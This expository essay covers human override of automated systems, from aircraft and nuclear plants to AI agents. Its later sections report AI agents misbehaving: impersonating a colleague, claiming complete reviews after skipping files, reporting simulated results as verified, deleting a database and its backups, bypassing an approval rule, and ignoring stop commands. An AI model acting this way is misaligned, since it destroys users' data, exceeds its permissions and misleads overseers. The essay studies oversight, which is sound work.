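Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the experiment could not support so strong a conclusion ("DOA" stands for degree of automation). They had several objections:

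- Only eight crews took part, which may be too few to reveal a difference.
- The valve failed, but the automated procedure system kept working. A system that helps people manage a fault might well improve their response to it.
- The experiment did not measure performance when nothing was wrong, so it could not test for a trade-off.
- To measure situation awareness, the researchers asked operators how important various readings had been. An operator may know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open.
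- The operators themselves reported more trouble staying involved as automation increased.

The objection about numbers is serious. With eight crews, a simple comparison of two conditions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is larger than about 1.1 standard deviations, which is very large. Jamieson and Skraaning later added data from two more scenarios, which gave them a much better chance of finding an effect, and still found none. This makes a large loss of performance unlikely in that control room for faults of that kind.

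The objection about the valve limits what the result means for human override. The result suggests that an operator with a helpful automatic system can still deal with broken equipment. It is weaker evidence about whether the operator could manage if the system itself gave a wrong instruction.

### What counts as a failure of automation?

The dispute over the valve widened in 2024, when Skraaning and Jamieson argued in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* that researchers had defined automation failure either too narrowly or too broadly. Experimenters usually make an automatic function stop working or give a wrong answer for no apparent reason. In several real aviation incidents, however, the software did what its designers intended but received false information from a sensor. Skraaning and Jamieson proposed counting these cases as failures too, along with cases where the design misleads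 its users.

A journal published Skraaning and Jamieson's article with 15 commentaries. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (Mumaw, 2024) argues that researchers should focus on how equipment shows pilots its state and behaviour, whether or not anything has broken. *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems* (Cooke) proposes studying failures across whole groups of people and machines. *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) offers another classification. Other critics pointed out that nobody had shown that people respond differently to the different kinds of failure on Skraaning and Jamieson's list.

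The exchange produced no agreed definition, but it exposed a gap in the evidence, because the failures that experimenters can most easily create may also be the easiest to recognise. A pilot gets a clear signal when an autopilot switches off with a loud warning, but may not get one when the autopilot keeps working from a false reading.

### Drivers and partly automated cars

Many drivers now have a job like the one Bainbridge described. A partly automated car steers and controls its speed, but its driver has to supervise it constantly. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies, which had 1,482 participants in total. Nineteen of the studies took place on real roads and the rest in simulators.

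Drivers were more likely to look away from the road and do other things, such as use a phone, when the automation was on. Their mental workload did not change significantly overall. In two of the road studies, drivers with experience of such a system were especially likely to do other tasks, which suggests that some people supervise the automation less closely as they get used to it.

Vasta and Biondi left out studies that looked only at how drivers take back control, so their result concerns the chance of noticing a problem. The takeover times discussed earlier cover what happens next. A driver looking at a phone may miss the signal to step in, even with plenty of skill and a working brake pedal.

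### The two 737 MAX crashes

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea about 12 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed about six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. Before both crashes, a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a false reading from one sensor.

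Boeing had added MCAS to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s. If a sensor measured too large an angle between the wing and the oncoming air, MCAS lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface on the tail. One activation could last more than nine seconds. Pilots could interrupt it with thumb switches on the control column, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they released the switches.

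Pilots could also turn off the stabiliser's electric motor with two cutout switches between their seats, then move the stabiliser with a hand-turned wheel. In principle, every crew had a way to override MCAS. Three crews faced the problem, including one that flew the Lion Air aircraft safely the night before it crashed.

| Flight | Signal | Understanding | Means and authority | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
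| Lion Air, 28 October 2018 | Yes, among other warnings | Partial: the crew saw that the stabiliser was moving wrongly but did not know why | Yes: they used the cutout switches | Enough |
| Lion Air, 29 October 2018 | Yes, among other warnings | Missing: the crew did not connect the problem with the cutout switches | The switches worked, but nobody used them | Several minutes, while the captain kept correcting the nose |
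| Ethiopian Airlines, 10 March 2019 | Yes, among other warnings | Partial: the crew knew about MCAS and the switches | Incomplete: the switches worked, but the crew could not turn the wheel | Less than four minutes after MCAS first activated |

Indonesia's accident investigators found that Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. Its activation also did not look like the fault pilots had trained for, in which the stabiliser moves continuously. The false sensor reading set off a stall warning that shook the control column, as well as alerts about airspeed and altitude. Pulling back on the column stopped automatic nose-down stabiliser movement on earlier 737s, but it did not stop MCAS.

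The Lion Air captain repeatedly corrected the nose with the thumb switches while the first officer searched a handbook for the right checklist. MCAS activated more than 20 times. The captain then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short, and the aircraft dived.

The previous night's crew had an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, which may have helped. After landing, their captain reported the faulty airspeed and altitude readings but not the continuous stall warning or that the crew had used the cutout switches. A fuller report would have given mechanics a better chance to find the faulty sensor and the next crew a reason to use the switches.

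By the time of the Ethiopian flight, Boeing and the FAA had told airlines how to respond. The first officer suggested using the cutout switches about half a minute after MCAS first activated, and the captain agreed. But the nose was already too low, and with the engines still at takeoff power, the plane was flying so fast that the force of the air made the manual trim wheel too hard to turn. The pilots couldn't use their thumb switches either, because on the MAX each cutout switch cut off all electrical control of the stabiliser. On the previous version of the 737, one of the cutout switches turned off only the automatic commands. The crew eventually seem to have restored electrical power to the stabiliser, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

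Ethiopia's investigators blamed MCAS. American investigators agreed that it played a central part, but thought the report should have said more about the crew, who did not reduce the engines' power. Both points can be true. The crew might have survived if they had slowed down early and corrected the nose before using the switches. But a safeguard that works only if people take several actions in the right order, during a stall warning and close to the ground, is much weaker than a switch that stops the fault.

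Boeing's safety case assumed that pilots would respond to an unwanted MCAS activation within a few seconds. According to a House of Representatives investigation, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to do so in a simulator in 2012, and judged the result catastrophic. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Boeing's later simulator tests did not include the other alarms that a false sensor reading would cause. The tests therefore gave pilots a clearer signal than the real crews received.

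The regulators had more time to step in than any of the pilots. In December 2018, the FAA estimated that the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came three months later. The version of MCAS the FAA approved in 2020 compares both sensors, activates only once for each high reading, and still lets pilots raise the nose by pulling on the column alone.

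### Who should have the last word?

Pilots can override the redesigned MCAS. Airbus took a different approach with the A320, which entered service in 1988. In normal conditions, its computers prevent the pilot from stalling the aircraft, rolling it too far or pulling more than 2.5 times the force of gravity, however hard the pilot moves the controls. The controls of Boeing's 777 and 787 resist a pilot who approaches a limit, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can go past it.

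People often cite the China Airlines 747 dive to argue for soft limits. The crew pulled about five times the force of gravity to recover, which damaged the aircraft but may have saved it. A hard limit would have prevented that maneuver. However, nobody knows whether a gentler recovery would have worked, and an aircraft with Airbus's limits would probably not have rolled over.

The A320 that landed on the Hudson River in January 2009, after geese disabled its engines, supports both sides. The software's hard limits let the captain fly slowly with little risk of stalling, and all 155 people survived. But the NTSB found that the software also weakened his last commands to raise the nose, so the aircraft may have hit the water harder than necessary.

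A false sensor reading can make a hard limit dangerous, as it did with MCAS. In November 2014, two of the three angle sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze in the same position after takeoff from Bilbao. The computers compared the three readings and rejected the one that differed, which was the only correct one. They then pushed the nose down, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the captain stopped the descent by holding the stick back. After consulting engineers on the ground, the crew turned off part of the system that supplied the false data, which removed the limit. They survived because they had height, time and expert advice, and because even this hard limit could be turned off by someone who knew how.

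Designers deciding whether the pilot or the computer should have the last word need to know which is more likely to be right when they disagree. Suppose they disagree in 100 dangerous situations, the computer is right in 90 of them, and every wrong choice causes an accident. There would then be 10 accidents with a hard limit and 90 with no limit. If all the correct pilots push through a soft limit, it does better than a hard one when more than about 89% of the mistaken pilots back down. If only half of them back down, there would be 45 accidents. Accident reports are a poor source for these numbers because a disagreement that ends safely may never appear in one.

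Pilots can also deliberately misuse their final control over the aircraft. In March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings A320 locked the captain out of the cockpit and set the autopilot to descend into the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard. The aircraft's limits did not prevent this, because a steady descent is a normal manoeuvre. The cockpit door, reinforced to keep out hijackers, kept the captain from getting back in to intervene.

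### Chernobyl

Before the explosion of 26 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine overrode several protections to test whether a slowing turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps. They disconnected the emergency cooling system and blocked several automatic shutdown signals, including one that would have stopped the reactor when the turbine stopped.

Early accounts blamed mainly these actions. In 1992 an advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency revised its view after learning more about the reactor's design. It concluded that disconnecting the emergency cooling had not affected the accident. Blocking the turbine signal may not have mattered much either, since an automatic shutdown at the start of the test might have destroyed the reactor anyway, about half a minute sooner.

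A different override did more harm. Before the test, the reactor's power had fallen almost to zero, and by-products of the nuclear reaction were holding it down. The operators raised it by withdrawing nearly all the control rods, leaving fewer in the core than the rules allowed. They could have let the reactor shut down, but they kept it running in an unstable state in which boiling water would increase the power.

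The last override at Chernobyl was the emergency shutdown button. It drove the control rods back into the core, but the rods had graphite sections that displaced water as they entered. Because almost all the rods started from the top, this briefly increased the reaction in the lower part of the core. The power surged, and the reactor exploded within seconds. Engineers had seen this effect at another plant in 1983, but the Chernobyl operators did not know the button could cause it.

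The operators at Three Mile Island also made the accident worse by overriding a safeguard when they cut the emergency cooling. At both plants, the operators had the means, the authority and some time to intervene, but they misunderstood the state of the reactor, so giving them more power to intervene would not have helped. An interlock that stopped the Chernobyl operators from withdrawing so many rods might have prevented that accident, but it would also have removed an opportunity for override.

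### Fewer overrides and fewer accidents

Airliners provide the best long record of what happens as more of the work is automated. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* groups jets into generations by technology. The fourth generation, which began with the A320, has computer-controlled flight with limits on what the pilot can do. It averaged 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights over the ten years to 2025. The third generation's rate was about three times as high.

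Airbus' *Accident Rates by Category & Generation* links technologies to reductions in specific kinds of accident. Third-generation aircraft introduced better navigation displays and a system that warns pilots when they are flying towards the ground. Their rate of fatal crashes into terrain while under the crew's control was 87% lower than the second generation's. The fourth generation's flight limits helped to reduce fatal accidents from loss of control by 91%, and that generation had no such accidents in the last decade.

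These two improvements have opposite effects on human override. The terrain warning gives pilots a signal, so it can turn a nominal opportunity to intervene into a usable one. The flight limits take some choices away from pilots. Both seem to have made flying safer.

The figures need some care because Airbus sells fourth-generation aircraft, and newer jets may also have better engines, maintenance and training. Airbus gives some of the credit to regulation, training and safety culture. Although the 737 MAX is recent, it lacks the fourth generation's flight limits, so its two crashes do not count against that generation.

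Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) also leaves out the Boeing 787 crash of June 2025, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet established its cause. If fourth-generation jets made half of the 35.2 million flights in 2025, including the crash would raise their ten-year average from 0.04 to about 0.046 accidents per million flights, which would barely change the comparison with the third generation. The rates also exclude suicides, so they would not include a crash like the Germanwings one.

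In the accidents that remain, people can still be badly placed to step in. In June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France A330, a fourth-generation aircraft, over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the computers stopped protecting the aircraft against a stall because they no longer had reliable data. The pilots had more than four minutes, working controls and a stall warning that sounded repeatedly, but they did not understand that the aircraft had stalled. All 228 people aboard died. As Bainbridge predicted, the automation had left the pilots to handle a rare and difficult case.

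Pilots can become worse at handling emergencies even as accidents become rarer. In an invented example, an older aircraft has ten dangerous situations per million flights and its pilots recover from 97% of them, which leaves 0.3 accidents per million flights. A newer aircraft has only one dangerous situation per million flights, but its less practised pilots recover from 90%, which leaves 0.1 accidents per million flights.

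| | Older aircraft | Newer aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous situations per million flights | 10 | 1 |
| Successful overrides per million flights | 9.7 | 0.9 |
| Accidents per million flights | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Pilots of the newer aircraft are more than three times as likely to fail in an emergency, and they make less than a tenth as many successful overrides. The newer aircraft still has only a third as many accidents per flight, but this advantage depends on its pilots keeping most of their skill. If the airline cut manual practice because of the good record, and its pilots then recovered from only 60% of dangerous situations, the newer aircraft would have 0.4 accidents per million flights, more than the older one.

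## Do AI agents leave more or fewer points for intervention?

Pilots and plant operators supervise machines that do a fairly narrow job, whereas an AI agent can do many kinds of work, such as writing software, sorting email and buying things. The agent uses a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text, to choose a series of actions towards a goal that a user describes in ordinary words. The user often has to supervise the agent as well, usually without training for that role.

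### A chance to intervene at every step

An agent works in a loop. The model receives the goal and a record of what has happened so far, then produces the next action, such as a command to open a file. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, carries out the action and adds the result to the record. This repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or the harness stops the loop.

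The harness can log each action, pause before it, or ask the user to approve it. An agent that updates the solvent depot's emergency plans in 60 steps therefore creates 60 nominal opportunities for override, while a supervisor might check an employee's work on the same plans only once. The agent can also usually wait without harm while the user decides, whereas a filling tank cannot.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes a run in which these opportunities would have been very unequal. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was stored, then copy it and start a server. The agent changed the name on its own chat account to "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and waited 81 turns for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied.

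Only two of the agent's 98 actions, renaming the account and messaging the wrong person, changed anything outside the agent. A user who spent 30 seconds approving each action would have needed 49 minutes. A user who saw only the request to rename the account might have spotted the problem in one minute.

More steps also bring more chances for error. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, an agent has just under a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. Wang, Wen and colleagues treat this only as a baseline, because agents can recover from some mistakes, and one mistake may make the next more likely.

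### Evidence that nobody used

The same researchers studied 95 failed runs, mostly by teams of agents answering research questions. The first error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through a run, long before the failure became visible. In 68 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven of those runs. One agent noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the result as verified.

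A person reading along would often have had a signal and plenty of time to intervene. But no people supervised these runs, so the study cannot show how many would have noticed. A language model following written instructions judged that human review could have reached the error in 31 of the 95 runs, and an independent automatic checker in 70. Nobody reran the agents with these extra checks in place.

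An overseer who reads only the agent's own summary has a weaker signal that something has gone wrong. Other research cited by Wang, Wen and colleagues found that, in 68% of runs, coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review. In 80% of those runs, or about 54% of the total, the agents reported a complete review or did not mention the gap. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that the most capable AI models are becoming harder to monitor.

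### How people supervise agents in practice

Many companies give their agents little autonomy. Melissa Pan and colleagues surveyed 86 deployed systems across 26 fields. Wang, Wen and colleagues report that 68% of the systems run for at most ten steps before someone intervenes, and that 74% rely mainly on human evaluation.

These figures suggest that most companies do not yet trust agents to work alone for long. They do not show that the people involved catch mistakes, and "evaluation" may mean judging a finished result instead of stopping an action. A ten-step limit may also become harder to keep as agents become capable of longer tasks, because a company that stops an agent every ten steps gives up much of the benefit. The length of task that agents can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long it would take a person, has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

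Agents with similar accuracy can need different amounts of supervision. In one comparison, two systems differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. To reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 tasks.

Review can also give people false confidence. In an experiment where 36 people supervised a coding agent, participants felt confident while missing defects that produced no error message. They tended to run general checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal a particular fault. They had the time and authority to intervene, but nothing alerted them to the defects because they had not run the tests that would have exposed them.

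Anthropic's 2026 data on how people use its agents are more encouraging. Experienced users let the agent proceed without approval more often than new users do, but they also interrupt it more often. They may be watching the work as it develops instead of checking each action in advance. If so, a fall in approvals does not mean that oversight has fallen by the same amount. However, experienced users may interrupt more because they give agents harder tasks that go wrong more often, and the higher rate does not show that they interrupt at the right moments.

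### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that using current agents weakens the abilities people need to supervise them.

Their argument starts with approval fatigue, in which people who have approved many requests stop paying close attention to new ones. The volume of material makes this worse. To judge an action properly, a user may need to follow the agent's plan, written reasoning, tool use and results, all of which an agent can produce faster than anyone can read. The user also gets less practice at the underlying work and so becomes worse at recognising mistakes. This last step extends Bainbridge's argument about plant operators to people who use agents.

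Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train models on signals from users, including whether users approve of the model's actions. A tired user may approve a plan because it sounds confident and is easy to skim. If developers count that approval as a success, training may produce more such plans, which users will then examine even less carefully.

The best-supported claim is that people take shortcuts. According to research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Other users wrongly took fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy. Several companies and developers also describe approval fatigue from their own experience.

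The evidence that skills decline is less direct. It includes users' accounts, research on older kinds of automation, and early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The essay findings do not show that overseeing an agent has the same effect, because someone who lets a model write an essay has handed over the task, whereas an overseer is supposed to keep thinking about it. Mitchell and colleagues present the feedback loop as a possibility, without a measured case, and call for more research on how these effects develop in different workplaces.

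Mitchell and colleagues also answer three alternative views, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise as they happen. They also doubt that people can adapt quickly enough, because agents keep changing. The difference between search engines and agents is real, but Anthropic's data give some support to the idea that people will adapt, since experienced users have evidently changed how they supervise agents.

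Mitchell and colleagues want better explanations and records, which others expect to solve the problem, but point out that an explanation can be wrong or can make a user trust a bad recommendation. A clearer screen also does little for someone who has been approving requests all day. That person needs a break, a colleague to take over or fewer requests.

The most ambitious alternative is for developers to make oversight unnecessary by aligning agents, which means making them reliably do what people intend. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated this, and that even a capable agent will face users who want conflicting things. They also doubt that training on users' preferences can achieve alignment, because people often prefer agreeable and confident answers to ones that make them think.

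Ordinary work gives little evidence of whether an overseer is still paying attention. If one request in 500 is harmful, a user who approves everything makes the right choice 99.8% of the time. The American missile warning officers were hard to assess for the same reason, since every warning they dismissed was false. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's work. If a reviewer catches 12 out of 20, the employer can estimate the reviewer's success rate and arrange a break or more training. They caution that employers could misuse such monitoring to judge performance. A reviewer who expects planted errors may also be more alert than usual.

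### What users could see and stop

Reports of accidents with agents provide another way to compare more and less autonomous systems. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, examined 695 incidents from two public databases. In 453 of them, the user took part in each of the agent's contributions. In the other 242, the agent took the lead and the user mainly delegated, approved or watched. Their counts give these percentages:

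| Problem | Missing condition | User took part throughout | Agent took the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users could not tell what the agent was doing | Signal | 4% | 8% |
| Users could not easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | Means | 10% | 15% |
| Someone tried to stop the agent or hand over to a person, but failed | Means | 6% | 7% |
| The failure was visible, but nobody had time to stop it | Time | 1% | 22% |
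| Nobody could undo or correct the harm | Means to repair it | 5% | 8% |

The largest difference by far is in time. This fits the fact that autonomous agents can complete several actions before a user looks at any of them.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues draw no conclusions from the size of such differences, because the databases contain only reported incidents. Like other accident records, they also omit most successful overrides. The percentages therefore describe how reported failures happened, not how often people fail to stop an agent.

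A coding agent doing a routine task deleted the main database of a company called PocketOS, along with its backups, in about nine seconds. Nobody could have noticed, understood and stopped the deletion in that time. The agent used an access token, a kind of digital key, that was meant for managing internet domains but also allowed deletion. Someone could have intervened earlier by limiting the token's permissions or keeping a backup where the token did not work. Because one action removed both the database and the safeguard against losing it, this was a common-cause failure.

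### The deleted emails

A director of alignment at Meta had somewhat longer to react in 2026, when an agent started deleting emails from her Gmail inbox. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can act through a person's own accounts. Wang, Zhu and colleagues report that it kept running after she repeatedly told it to stop. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she said. She had to get to her computer and shut down the program directly. By then the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

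She had two ways to intervene once the deletions began:

| Condition | Stop commands from the phone | Shutting down the program at the computer |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Yes: she saw the emails disappearing | Yes |
| Understanding | Enough: she knew the agent had to stop | Enough |
| Means | No: the commands did not work | Yes |
| Authority | Yes: it was her inbox and her agent | Yes |
| Time | Enough to send several commands | Too little to save the first 200 emails, but enough to stop further deletions |

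She had only a nominal chance to intervene from the phone, like the operators at Buncefield, whose on-screen emergency stop had never been connected. She could intervene from the computer, but reaching it took up much of the available time. A late override was still worth making, as it was at Knight Capital.

Stopping the agent was safe, so she did not need to work out why it was deleting emails, and her expertise was of little help. A beginner with a working stop button on the phone would have done better than she did without one.

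The incident also shows a weakness in controlling an agent through conversation. Wang, Zhu and colleagues observe that a prohibition typed into a prompt has the same standing as any other instruction, so the agent may not treat it as a firm limit. A stop control is more dependable if it acts directly on the harness or cuts off access to the account. A chat window that accepts the word "stop" without stopping anything fits Gaube and colleagues' warning that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but unable to do so.

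The user probably had an earlier opportunity to intervene too. If the software allowed it, she could have let the agent read and label emails but not delete them. She would have had plenty of time to make that choice, but no sign yet of how much it mattered.

### Are these normal accidents?

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply the work of Perrow and Leveson to AI. They argue that a model's good scores on AUC, a common performance measure, cannot show that an AI system is safe, because the system also includes other software, its users, the company that runs it and the pressures on that company.

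An outage at Amazon in December 2025 illustrates the argument. Amazon normally required two people to approve changes to a live system. An engineer assigned Amazon's Kiro agent to fix a bug, and the agent inherited the engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the rule. It deleted and recreated part of the system, and a service in mainland China was unavailable for about 13 hours. The access rights and the approval rule may each have made sense for human engineers, but once an agent had that access, the rule no longer gave people a chance to stop the change, even though it was still formally in place.

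Perrow's theory explains such an accident only if no one could reasonably have foreseen the interaction. Kroll and colleagues reject the idea that disasters such as *Challenger* and Bhopal were freak results of complexity, stressing that people knew about the hazards beforehand and that organisations failed to act. Perrow does not count them as true system accidents either. Giving a program more access than it needs is also a familiar hazard, so the Amazon and PocketOS incidents are weak evidence that accidents with agents are inevitable.

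Kroll and colleagues therefore look for intervention points in the organisation, well before an agent or model starts work. Their examples include a model that American healthcare providers used to choose patients for extra care. Its developers used past spending as a measure of how ill people were. Black patients had received less care for the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias and had time to change the measure, but they did not understand this flaw, so more frequent approval requests would not have helped them. Kroll and colleagues recommend senior safety staff and rewards for habitual critics, who might question such measures early enough.

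Tight coupling is easier to change in agents than in a chemical plant, because a company can make an agent wait before it sends a payment but cannot pause a chemical reaction in the same way. When several agents work together, the way they pass on information also affects how well they perform despite faults. In an experiment with 29,000 runs, researchers put faults into the messages between agents. Teams in which agents communicated as equals still completed 53% of their tasks, while teams that worked in a fixed sequence or a hierarchy completed only about 3%. According to Wang, Wen and colleagues, the equal teams did better because the correct information could still arrive by another path.

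This supports Perrow's suggestion that extra connections sometimes provide a way around a failure. But connections also spread harmful material. In a different experiment, malicious content in shared documents reached 60 to 80% of the agents. An extra connection helps a person or agent correct a mistake only if it brings independent information.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, detect unexpected behaviour, interpret and reverse its output, and halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. The Act separately requires the organisation that uses the system to give this job to competent people with the necessary authority.

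Together, these rules cover signal, understanding, means and authority. Article 14 does not specify how much time an overseer must have, although time is the condition that differed most across the reported incidents.

The Act entered into force in August 2024, but the EU has delayed its rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) also points out that many agents will not count as high-risk. The category mainly covers safety components of products and listed uses in areas such as education and the justice system. An agent that tidies a private inbox would probably fall outside it.

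Gardhouse and colleagues also find a gap between the duties of the provider and those of the organisation using the system. The provider must design and explain oversight measures, but the Act does not clearly require the organisation to put all of them into practice. An overseer could therefore have a working stop button but be given no time to watch the agent.

Their broader criticism is that Article 14 assumes people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and then stop or reverse it. They doubt that emergency switches will always work, because designers must specify the triggers in advance and agents often face new situations. This is a good objection to automatic switches, but it applies less to a button that a person presses. The owner of the Gmail inbox, for example, knew that something was wrong without a list of triggers.

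### Fewer and better approval requests

Approval fatigue gives designers a reason to ask for approval less often. They can vary the level of oversight according to an action's risk and reversibility. The agent might open files freely, group edits for the user to review, and wait for explicit permission before deleting data or spending money. Mitchell and colleagues recommend setting such limits in advance so that users can save their attention for decisions that need human judgement.

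An invented example shows why this could work. An agent takes 100 actions, one of which would do serious harm. If the user must approve all 100, they spend five seconds on each and catch the harmful one 30% of the time. With grading, the harness asks about only five actions. The user spends a minute on each and would catch the harmful one 80% of the time.

| | Approve everything | Approve risky actions only |
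|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 | 5 |
| User's total time | 8 minutes 20 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Chance of stopping the harm if the grading is perfect | 30% | 80% |
| Chance if the grading misses 40% of harmful actions | 30% | 48% |

Removing 95 nominal opportunities makes the user more likely to stop the harm. On these figures, grading remains better unless it misses more than 62.5% of harmful actions. This result assumes that people use the extra time well, which the experiment with the coding agent gives some reason to doubt.

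To grade an action, the harness also has to predict its effects. The token used to delete PocketOS's database looked like one for managing domains. Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe another incident, in which Google's Antigravity agent was clearing temporary files for one project and ran a command that deleted everything on a section of the user's drive. A system that graded the task by its description might have classed it as routine. Grading by the files and accounts a command can reach would be safer but produce more requests.

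An agent can fail to ask for approval even when it has a clear rule to do so. OpenAI designed its Operator agent to ask users for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, but when a journalist asked it to find cheap eggs nearby, it bought a dozen for about $31 without asking.

### Undoing what an agent has done

Rollback, which returns a system to an earlier saved state, can let people override an agent's action after it has happened. This helps when the agent works too fast for anyone to stop it. For example, a programmer can restore yesterday's version of the code, and a company can restore a database from a backup the agent could not reach.

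Restoring the agent's own state does not always correct its mistake. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that restoring it would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would probably have made the same mistake again. In those cases, an overseer would have needed to understand the fault and correct the instructions before restarting.

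Rollback is even less effective once an action has affected the outside world. Restoring the sender's computer to an earlier state does not unsend a message. One agent removed a person from a waiting list while testing a booking system and could not restore their place. That person had no connection with the agent or its user, so they had no chance to intervene.

Restarting an agent can also repeat an action. Suppose an agent pays a bill, but the confirmation never arrives. If the user restores the state from before the payment, the agent may pay again. In one test, agents that simply retried after losing a confirmation duplicated the action in 53% of trials. Engineers can reduce duplicates by attaching a unique code to each request, so that the receiving service recognises a repeat. In another test, these codes cut them from 28% to 4%. This is harder with agents because the model may word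 the second request differently, which may lead the service to treat it as new.

A better approach for some actions is to delay their permanent effects. The harness can hold outgoing messages and payments until a person or an automatic check approves the whole group. Deleted files can go to a folder that the agent cannot empty. If OpenClaw had been able to delete emails only by moving them to such a folder, and the folder kept them for 30 days, the user would have had that long to recover them.
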